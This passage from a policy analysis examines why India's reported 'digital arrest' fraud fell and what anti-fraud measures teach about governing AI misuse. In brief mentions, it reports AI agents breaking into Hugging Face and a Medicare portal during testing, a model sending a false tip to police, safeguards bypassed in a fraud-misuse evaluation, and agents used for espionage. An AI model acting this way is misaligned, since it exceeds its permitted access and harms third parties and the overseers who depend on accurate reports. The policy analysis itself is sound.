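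The surge in complaints is consistent with a campaign that also encouraged reporting, since it gave people who had lost a little, or had only received a call, a reason to come forward. People who recognised the script could also hang up, which would reduce losses. A campaign about one script would not be expected to reduce other frauds, and India's losses to investment fraud did stay very high. The Home Ministry official who spoke to ThePrint credited text alerts, recorded messages, advertisements and the broadcast.

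That official has an obvious interest in the answer, and the explanation doesn't fit the pattern perfectly. The campaigns continued through 2025, but monthly losses hardly changed after the first drop, and the Sachdevas lost their savings almost a year after the broadcast. Perhaps the warnings quickly reached everyone they were going to persuade, and the remaining victims either hadn't heard them or didn't connect them with the supposed officer on their screen.

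Complaints could also have fallen because digital arrests stopped being news. The Supreme Court of India recorded that other victims came forward as soon as it took up the couple's case in October 2025. Complaints came in at a lower rate in 2026 than in 2025 despite that publicity, which counts somewhat against the idea that people had lost interest in reporting.

Call blocking could explain the fall in losses just as well. Gangs abroad suddenly lost a nearly free way to make their calls show Indian numbers, and some would have needed weeks to replace it. Blocking alone should also have reduced complaints immediately, but they rose. The broadcast could have hidden the effect of the blocking.

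At a meeting of India's human rights commission in June 2026, the telecom regulator TRAI said that most digital arrest fraud had shifted to internet calling services such as WhatsApp, according to Sharma. The filter does not cover these services. If the shift had not hindered the gangs, losses should have climbed back during 2025, but they didn't. A stranger's WhatsApp call may be less convincing than one that seems to come from a Delhi police number, or the warnings may have kept losses down while the gangs adapted.

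General complaints about spam calls in India rose from 19.38 lakh in 2024 to 31.09 lakh in 2025, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *India reports 31 lakh complaints against spam calls and digital arrest scams*, but this measure is too broad to help explain why reported digital arrests fell while US impersonation losses rose.

Nobody can separate the effects of the filter and the campaign using national figures, because both covered the whole country and began within the same fortnight. I4C's registry of suspect accounts had also started only the month before.

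### Payment checks

The registry was therefore also in place when losses first fell, but the phone number risk grades came only in May 2025. Neither seems likely to have caused the initial drop. A new registry would have had few reported accounts to check against, and it would have applied to every kind of fraud.

The registry's later growth gives a rough test of whether declined transactions represent prevented losses. Their value rose from ₹9,055 crore in February 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025*) to ₹25,698 crore by the end of June. If most of that extra ₹16,600 crore had been money on its way to criminals, India's losses should have fallen sharply in the first half of the year, unless criminals had attempted vastly more theft. Losses came to ₹10,178 crore, according to Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation site that summarises government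 data, which is only about ₹1,070 crore below half of the 2025 total.

Payment checks may still have helped recently. Figures in a Kuvera blog post imply that digital arrest victims lost about ₹96 crore a month from January to May 2026, which leaves only ₹55 crore a month for June to August in the status report's total. The checks were expanding quickly then, so they could plausibly explain the drop. But the figures for the latest months are the most likely to rise as late complaints arrive, and a blog post is weak evidence of a turning point.

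### Police work in India

The government told Parliament that police had made 16,840 arrests for cybercrime, according to NewsMobile's *Centre Highlights Nationwide Crackdown On Cybercrime*. But police opened fewer formal cases, which weakens the argument that deterrence explains the fall in reported digital arrests. ThePrint reported that complaints about all cyber fraud rose 24% in 2025 while First Information Reports fell from 66,370 to 55,484, so police opened a case for about 2% of complaints. Home Ministry sources said that banks and police were blocking money before complaints turned into formal cases. This may help victims, but an account holder who loses access to some stolen money has less to fear than one who faces prosecution.

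Complaints had been falling for about a year when the Supreme Court assigned digital arrest cases to the CBI on 1 December 2025, so the federal investigation came too late to have started the fall. The CBI then set a threshold of ₹10 crore in losses for taking a case, and by February 2026 it had identified only three, according to the Supreme Court of India. The Sachdevas' loss was about a tenth of the threshold.

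By August the CBI had registered ten cases. In one of them, investigators identified 238 victims, traced about ₹80 crore through 67 first-layer accounts and searched 93 places in 16 states, Bar and Bench reported. The average victim in that case lost about ₹34 lakh, far below the threshold. A committee of government departments has therefore suggested that the CBI lower the limit or combine losses caused by the same network. Combining losses makes more sense, because a gang that takes ₹30 lakh from each of 200 people steals six times as much as one that takes ₹10 crore from a single industrialist.

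In September 2026 the CBI searched 89 locations in 20 states and arrested three people as part of Operation Chakra-VI, an investigation of three digital arrest cases, according to Free Press Journal. Losses had already halved before these searches, so the searches can't explain that fall, though they may eventually reduce fraud by making mule accounts harder to rent.

### Scam compounds abroad

Scam compounds in Southeast Asia run much of this fraud. IANS reported that 45% of India's cyber fraud complaints in 2025 involved scams originating in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. Raids that closed enough compounds should reduce digital arrests, but they should also reduce investment fraud in both India and the United States, because the same kind of compound runs it.

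In 2025, investment fraud accounted for 76% of the money Indians lost to fraud. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. A source told ThePrint that more than 500 workers had returned to India from scam compounds that year. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams, so the returned workers are a very small share. ThePrint concluded that the crackdown had had little impact, because arresting agents and mule account holders in India does little harm to an industry based abroad.

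Scam compounds divide their work by language, and a digital arrest needs people who can pass for Indian officers. Even a small raid that removed a few hundred Hindi speakers could therefore disrupt digital arrests without affecting scams in English or Chinese. This might have contributed to the decline in 2025, but it doesn't explain the drop in late 2024, and nobody has published figures on what the returning workers did.

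The United States is trying to target the money of the people who run the compounds. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced the Scam Center Strike Force, led by the US Attorney's Office in Washington, DC, with the FBI and the Secret Service. It said the force had already seized more than $400 million in cryptocurrency, equal to about 6% of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Seizures can hurt organisers whom American police cannot arrest, and courts can use the money to repay victims. The strike force began too late to have much effect on the American figures for 2025, and it was set up to pursue mostly investment fraud, not government impersonation.

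### Call centres in India that defraud Americans

Many impostors who call Americans work from call centres in Indian cities, much closer to Indian police than the compounds are. For years they have posed as US tax officials, Microsoft technicians and bank security staff. Joint operations by the FBI and Indian law enforcement led to about 175 arrests in 2025. That year the FBI received about 80,000 complaints of government impersonation and fake technical support, with losses of $2.9 billion, or roughly 460 complaints for every arrest. This ratio is only a rough guide to a caller's risk of arrest, because some of those frauds had nothing to do with India and one arrested manager may have been responsible for thousands of calls.

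These arrests complicate any comparison of the two countries. When Indian police raid a Kolkata call centre that targets Americans, the FBI's count can fall without any change in India's, because the victims don't complain to the Indian portal. For the same reason, the police get little credit at home for such a raid and have no local victims pressing them to act. Prosecutors also need evidence from the victims in the United States. The FBI's complaints can supply it, which is probably the most useful part of the cooperation.

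Indian measures could also make the American figures worse. The call filter and the payment checks protect Indian phones and bank accounts. A gang with good English speakers that found Indians harder to rob might turn to Americans. The FBI's figures for 2025 are compatible with that, but also with changes in where victims report and a general growth in fraud. Lead lists and scripts seized in joint raids could show whether gangs switched targets if investigators dated them and compared the targets' nationalities before and after October 2024.

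### Changes in how officials sort complaints

The Rajya Sabha series covers "digital arrest scams and related cyber crimes". The government's reports to the Supreme Court give the same number for 2024 but describe the complaints simply as digital arrest. If officials counted related crimes in 2024 and left some of them out later, that change would explain part of the fall. India has no specific offence of digital arrest, so no legal definition keeps the category stable.

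Kuvera's running totals use the same annual figures from 2022 onwards, which suggests a single series, but staff may not have sorted complaints the same way throughout. A person who loses money to a fake customs officer on WhatsApp might choose "digital arrest" from a menu after hearing the prime minister use the term, but "impersonation" a year later.

Sorting can't be the whole explanation, because Karnataka's police count registered cases rather than portal complaints, and their count fell by 69%. But sorting could easily explain a fifth or a third of the national decline, and no published figure rules that out.

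### Whether the gangs moved to other frauds

If gangs had switched from digital arrests to other scams, losses to other cyber fraud should have grown by about as much as digital arrest losses fell. The 2023 total below comes from Telangana Today's *Indians lost a whopping Rs 22,845 crore to cyber fraud in 2024* (2025).

| Period | All cyber fraud | Digital arrest | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
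| 2023 | ₹7,465 crore | ₹339 crore | ₹7,126 crore |
| 2024 | ₹22,845 crore | ₹1,936 crore | ₹20,909 crore |
| 2025 | ₹22,495 crore | About ₹1,211 crore | About ₹21,284 crore |
| First half of 2026 | ₹10,178 crore | About ₹540 crore | About ₹9,640 crore |

Between 2024 and 2025, digital arrest losses fell by about ₹725 crore and losses from other frauds rose by about ₹375 crore. These figures are too uncertain to show that gangs recovered half of their lost digital arrest income through other frauds. IANS put the 2025 total at ₹19,813 crore in early January 2026, and within weeks the ministry's figure was ₹22,495 crore. That revision was almost four times the fall in digital arrest losses.

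The figure for the first half of 2026 may also be revised upward. Doubling it gives about ₹20,400 crore for the year, 9% below 2025, but a revision as large as the previous one would put the year slightly above 2025. Complaint numbers don't show whether gangs switched to other kinds of fraud either. Complaints about all cyber fraud rose by more than five lakh in 2025, about eight times the fall in digital arrest complaints, so the increase could include fraud by gangs that had switched.

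Digital arrests never accounted for more than about a tenth of the money in these totals, so ending them entirely would do little to reduce what Indians lose to cyber fraud. On present evidence, the reduction hasn't made Indians noticeably safer from fraud overall. Total losses tripled in 2024 and then stopped growing. They might have kept rising without the call filter, the holds and the payment checks, but they could also have levelled off because the gangs had already reached most of the people likely to invest in a fake trading scheme.

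### How to find the cause

I4C could remove some of this uncertainty with little effort. It could draw a random sample of perhaps 2,000 complaints from each year since 2023 and have the same staff classify them all under one written definition, without knowing the year. That would measure how much of the fall came from changes in how complaints were classified. Publishing monthly figures by state, payment method and how the caller made contact would show whether the decline began with calls displaying Indian numbers, which would support the filter explanation, or with phone and WhatsApp calls at the same time, which would support the awareness explanation.

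Complaints would still leave out people who never report. Each year, surveyors could ask a large random sample of people whether anyone had tried to arrest them by video, whether they paid and whether they told the police. Sharma reported that the CBI also has an AI chatbot that checks whether a CBI notice is genuine. The number of forged notices people submit each month would be an early measure of attempts, including failed ones, though publicity for the chatbot would affect that number.

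The best way to test new measures is to introduce them in stages, in random order. India could do this with a time-based "kill switch" for audio and video calls, meant to interrupt the long calls that digital arrests depend on. In August 2026 the Supreme Court asked the IT ministry, DoT and I4C to examine the idea, and SCC Online reports that the court asked for a note on feasibility, safeguards and alternatives. If the government goes ahead, it could start with randomly chosen carriers or states and add the others over the following year. Customers who don't yet have the switch would then serve as the comparison group that the October 2024 measures lack. WhatsApp and similar services would have to take part, or the trial would mainly test the switch on calls the gangs have stopped using.

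At the 2026 rate of about 2,700 complaints a month, a trial that split the states into two equal groups would have about 1,370 in each. If complaints were independent, the groups would usually differ by about 50 by chance, so the effect of a measure that prevented 10% of digital arrests should be detectable within a few months. But gangs cause complaints to arrive in clusters, so the trial would have to run longer. Detecting a change in losses would take longer still, because a few victims account for so much of the money. Researchers should count every kind of fraud that customers report, because otherwise the measure would appear to work when a gang had only switched scripts.

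Comparing states that already differ is a weaker substitute. By August 2026, 19 states had adopted e-Zero FIR, a system for registering a cybercrime case electronically wherever the crime took place, and only 14 had formally set up a cybercrime coordination centre. The comparison would be easy, but states that moved early may also have better police, more educated customers or more reports of fraud, any of which could explain a difference in outcomes. Comparing banks with and without MuleHunter could also mislead. If gangs moved their mule accounts to banks without the tool, the banks using it would look successful even if victims lost just as much.

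In the United States, randomising by carrier or bank would be harder because no single agency controls the carriers or the banks. The disagreement between the FBI and the FTC is easier to resolve. The two agencies could match a sample of their 2024 and 2025 reports by name, date and amount to see how many victims complained to both and how many to only one. If the FBI's new complainants would previously have complained only to the FTC, much of the apparent doubling would disappear.

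## What the fraud response teaches about governing AI misuse

Most measures that India and the United States use against impersonation fraud protect the phone line, the bank account or the victim rather than restricting the criminal's AI tools. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have, rather than changing which capabilities companies build and who can use them. Avoidance measures, such as cutting off a gang's SIM cards, make the harmful use more difficult or risky. Defence measures, such as delaying a payment, stop it from succeeding. Remedies, such as freezing the money in a mule account, limit the damage afterwards.

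Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators can watch a handful of developers, but not everyone who can afford a capable model. There is little evidence about adaptation, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Since nobody has isolated the effect of any single anti-fraud measure, lessons for other kinds of misuse have to be based mainly on reasoning about how the measures work.

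### Controls at points every fraud must pass

An impersonator has to reach the victim and get paid, and licensed companies run most of the channels used for both. Blocking a false number or holding a suspicious payment doesn't depend on whether the criminal used AI, so such controls should keep working however good voice cloning becomes.

This is only partly true even in fraud, because criminals also use WhatsApp, couriers and cryptocurrency. Many other misuses of AI don't involve a payment, which is a bigger problem.

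Some AI-assisted hacking involves no payment for a bank to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that used agents built on Anthropic's model Claude for cyber-espionage. Once a hacker has copied a document, nobody can freeze the copy. The nearest equivalent to a payment is the software flaw the hacker needs to get in. Fixing the flaw blocks attackers whether or not they use AI, but no regulator can make every server owner install the fix. There are also many more flaws to fix, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that new models increased the number found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Bernardi and colleagues suggest sharing information about attacks and keeping backups, such as spare power for hospitals. These measures limit the damage but leave many attackers free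 to try again.

The options for stopping fake political audio depend on how it reaches people. The fake Biden calls used the phone network, so the FCC could pursue the carrier. If someone posts the same recording on social media, the platform can remove it, but people may already have heard it and shared it. Nobody can reverse a false belief the way a bank reverses a transfer, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning the election in extreme cases. Delay is also more dangerous with political audio than with payments. Holding a genuine payment for an hour usually does little harm, but a platform that held back a genuine recording of a candidate until after the vote could change the result.

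The lesson therefore applies to misuses that depend on something a regulated company supplies and can withhold for a while with little harm. AI-assisted work on biological weapons may be one, since even someone with expert instructions needs physical materials. The *International AI Safety Report* lists screening DNA orders as an example of resilience, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests targeting the physical supply chain.

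### What controls on the models can add

Controls on AI models matter most where misuse cannot be stopped later. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that safeguards make a difference. The researchers asked language models for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft, partly by splitting the requests into innocent-looking questions. The models gave little usable information unless the testers used advanced methods to get around the safeguards. Two downloadable models that had been retrained to remove their safeguards gave the most useful answers.

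The small benefit to criminals in this test is only partly reassuring, because the test measured the benefit of information, and experienced scammers already know how to run a romance scam. A model that writes to 500 victims at once still saves a gang a great deal of work.

The result for the two retrained models also shows the limit of safeguards, since a supplier can't close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computer. The Singapore Consensus links downloadable models to many misuse incidents, and the German Marshall Fund's *When Robots Go Phishing* cites a 2025 warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency about malicious AI systems running on local servers. But the espionage group used a commercial service, and Anthropic disrupted its campaign. Offering the most capable models only as monitored services at first, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend, would give defenders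 time to prepare before similar models become free to download. That time could be valuable against hacking but is less useful against voice cloning, because capable cloning tools are already free.

### Proving what is genuine

Fakes get harder to detect as they improve, but a more convincing fake doesn't make a digital signature any easier to forge. This is the argument for signing genuine calls and recordings instead of trying to detect synthetic ones.

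*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that good detectors could be about 95% accurate on images and video from known AI tools if nobody is trying to fool them. Research it cites found that deliberate attacks can cut the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and for some detectors below 30%. Fake audio is harder to detect because recordings vary so much in language, accent and quality. As detectors improve, people will also be more inclined to believe them when they are wrong.

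The main system for signing media is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches to a file a list of statements about its origin, any edits and any use of AI. The program or camera ties the list to that file and signs the list with a private key. Other software can then check who signed the list and whether anyone has altered it, much as a phone company checks the token on a call.

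Few images have these credentials so far. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the news industry's technical standards body, had found them on only 15 of 6,845 images sampled from websites. Two of the 15 failed the check, one because the image had changed after signing and the other because the certificate had expired. Screenshots and most uploads also remove credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which treats their presence as evidence but draws no conclusion from their absence.

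| Weakness | Signed calls in the US | Signed media |
|---|---|---|
| Partial adoption | About half of calls arrive signed | 0.22% of the images IPTC sampled |
| Lost signatures | Older phone networks drop the token | Screenshots and most uploads remove the credentials |
| Truthful signature, dishonest content | A scammer calls from a rented number | A camera signs a photograph of a staged scene |
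| False signature | A carrier vouches for a number its customer has no right to use | A camera signs an AI-generated image |

The last weakness has already appeared in practice. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one official checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The standard doesn't require tools to check for revoked certificates. The American phone system is stricter in this respect, because carriers must refuse calls from a company that the FCC has removed from its database.

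Signing has a deeper problem when only some people do it, because a forger can remove the credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this fails only if people treat missing credentials as suspicious. That would be unfair unless nearly all genuine content had them. The FCC has proposed a similar approach for phones, which would require most unsigned internet calls to be blocked. This is feasible because the FCC regulates the companies that carry the calls. No regulator has similar power over everyone who takes photographs, and old family pictures will never have signatures.

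Marking the fakes instead works even less well. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an auditor posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105. This was partly because platforms don't always read one another's markers, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. The test content came from cooperative companies' tools, whereas a criminal would choose a tool that adds no marker.

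Signatures can also expose honest people. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in August 2026, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, and its credentials could identify her.

Proof that a call or message is genuine seems most useful for a few senders that the public knows will always provide it. India is attempting this with phone numbers beginning with 1600 for banks, and the British government is trying out credentials on some official content, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026). Such proof would do little for the victim of a digital arrest, who doesn't know what a genuine call from the CBI looks like and is unlikely to notice a missing signature. The rule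 that police never arrest anyone by video call works better because the victim can apply it without any technology.

### Fast reporting and later investigation

Victims of fraud in India need to call the 1930 helpline quickly because banks can hold stolen money only until the criminals move it. If other AI misuse also spreads quickly, authorities should seek early reports, even incomplete ones, and share them with whoever can act.

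*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describe how existing schemes for AI incidents are designed differently.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 1930 system | Any victim | Nothing is compulsory; any fraud loss qualifies | None, but delay reduces the chance of a hold |
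| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | The developer | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
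| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | The same developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |

A cloned-voice call that empties a pensioner's account would fall well short of California's threshold for reporting AI incidents, as would much more dramatic events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the break-in didn't have to be reported, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy institute GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Many countries have no reporting rule at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which surveyed jurisdictions outside the leading AI powers, recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents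 and 78 cases where one was missing.

Companies have also been slow to detect and report incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia in July, but the company didn't notice until late September. A 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't have helped during those two months, because the company didn't yet know about the incident.

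Fraud lines avoid this problem by taking reports from victims, who are usually the first to know their money is gone. AI incident-reporting schemes rely mostly on reports from developers. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on helping the public to report, and cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Public databases don't fill the gap, because they hold only what journalists have published or people have volunteered, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Developers also can't report misuse of models that run on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting to cover these models too, and cite researchers in Toronto who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

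Fraud reports are also useful because India's I4C passes suspect accounts to banks. Cal OES, California's emergency office, keeps the reports it collects under SB 53 confidential. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain them through records requests and that even legislators may get redacted versions. This protects company secrets, but another company with the same weakness as the one reporting may never hear about it.

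Speed may matter less for AI incidents than for fraud, mainly because there is often nothing left to freeze. Reports of AI incidents are valuable for what others can learn from them, which takes careful investigation, and a hasty report may get the cause wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) also describes the risk that companies will write less candidly if their reports can be used against them in court. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and honestly, together with independent investigations of serious cases.

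When hackers use a new method, a two-line warning on the first day can help the next target without cutting the investigation short, because the explanation can follow in a month. The European Commission's draft templates already call for little about causes at first and leave the rest to a final report. In October 2026, three US agencies also published voluntary practices for sharing information about incidents in which a model almost escaped its operator's control. But the practices don't count actions directed by an attacker as such incidents, so they weren't designed for cases where a criminal tells a model what to do.

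Fraud lines could fill part of that gap at little cost by asking victims a few standard questions, such as whether the voice sounded like a particular person and whether they have a recording. This would produce better data on the use of AI than waiting for victims to mention it.

### Who should have the duty to prevent harm

Preventing harm usually costs least when the law gives the duty to whoever can do it most cheaply. The Danish and American evidence on warnings suggests that this is rarely the customer. Four kinds of company could take on the duty instead.

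| Company | What it can see | Useful duty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | Scripts, uploaded voices and customers' payment details | Check consent and keep records | Fraud without AI, or with a downloaded model |
| Phone company | The number and the customer who rents the line | Verify both | Calls within apps |
| Messaging platform | Accounts, devices and calling patterns | Close suspicious accounts quickly | What people say on encrypted calls |
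| Bank | The payment, the payee and the customer's usual habits | Question unusual payments and vet new accounts | What happens to withdrawn cash |

When a criminal tricks someone into making a payment, the bank is usually the best choice, because it sees the transfer regardless of what story the criminal told or which AI tool, if any, they used.

Messaging platforms probably have too few duties. They carry the video calls that digital arrests depend on, but neither country makes them pay any part of victims' losses. If they had to, they would have more reason to look for new accounts that call strangers and keep them on video for ten hours.

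The response depends on the type of misuse. The company that wrote a flawed program can usually fix it once for everybody, although customers still have to install the fix. For fake audio of a politician, the voice-cloning company can block well-known voices, and the platform can limit how far a recording spreads.

Governments often assign liability to the company they can reach instead of the one that could prevent fraud at the lowest cost. A foreign voice-cloning service may be able to prevent misuse cheaply but be impossible to sue, so a domestic bank ends up paying for its failures. A company may also seem able to prevent fraud at the lowest cost only because much of the burden falls on its customers, for example when a bank blocks their genuine payments. Dividing liability, as Britain does between the sending and receiving banks, is reasonable because regulators don't have to identify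 a single best party and can change the shares as they learn more.

Regulators have duties too. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that governance bodies are responsible only for making somebody else address a risk, and that blaming them would be like blaming judges for crime. This understates the state's role in India, where police ask banks to hold money and the central bank will pay most of the compensation for small losses. Only the police can arrest the people who recruit mule account owners, although banks can close the accounts.

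### Appeals against mistakes

Fast controls take effect before anyone has proved wrongdoing, so some of them will harm innocent people. Mistakes will be common even if the software is good. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are mule accounts, and its software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 mule accounts and 999 honest ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts will be honest. The agencies that announce how much fraud they stopped don't suffer the harm from these mistakes, and only complaints make that harm visible.

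Appeals against account freezes could give criminals time to move the money, and gangs could flood the system with complaints. These are good reasons not to hold a hearing before a freeze, but they don't justify refusing a review soon afterwards. If the authorities published how many freezes they reverse, the public could see whether the software that flags accounts was improving.

AI companies need something similar if governments press them to look for misuse. A security researcher testing a client's network may ask a model much the same questions as a hacker would, and could lose their account mid-job. When a company blocks a whole subject, the people affected have no individual decision to challenge. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of restrictions on virology, which might hinder bioterrorists but also students and scientists.

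Appeals can't correct every error. Young and colleagues warn of attacks that make authentic recordings appear synthetic. If the public dismisses someone's authentic video as fake, that person may have nobody to appeal to.

### Which lessons depend on the country

India's controls depend heavily on one main payments regulator and registered SIM cards. A country without these would have to set them up first, and voters might reject SIM registration over privacy. In the United States, where payments and phone calls pass through many more companies under several regulators, agreed standards such as call signing are a more realistic starting point.

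A single reporting platform like India's would be harder to build in the United States because the country has so many banks and regulators, and changing who bears fraud losses would take an act of Congress.

The United States is better placed than India to control AI models. Many of the largest AI suppliers are American, so US authorities can demand records or changes from companies that Indian regulators can influence mainly by controlling access to the Indian market.

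Both countries need an appeals process, but for different reasons. An error in India's shared list of suspect accounts can affect a person at more than one bank, so the authorities need a way to correct it everywhere. An American whose bank closes an account by mistake may be able to open one elsewhere, but has no national complaint system like the one India's Supreme Court ordered for frozen accounts.
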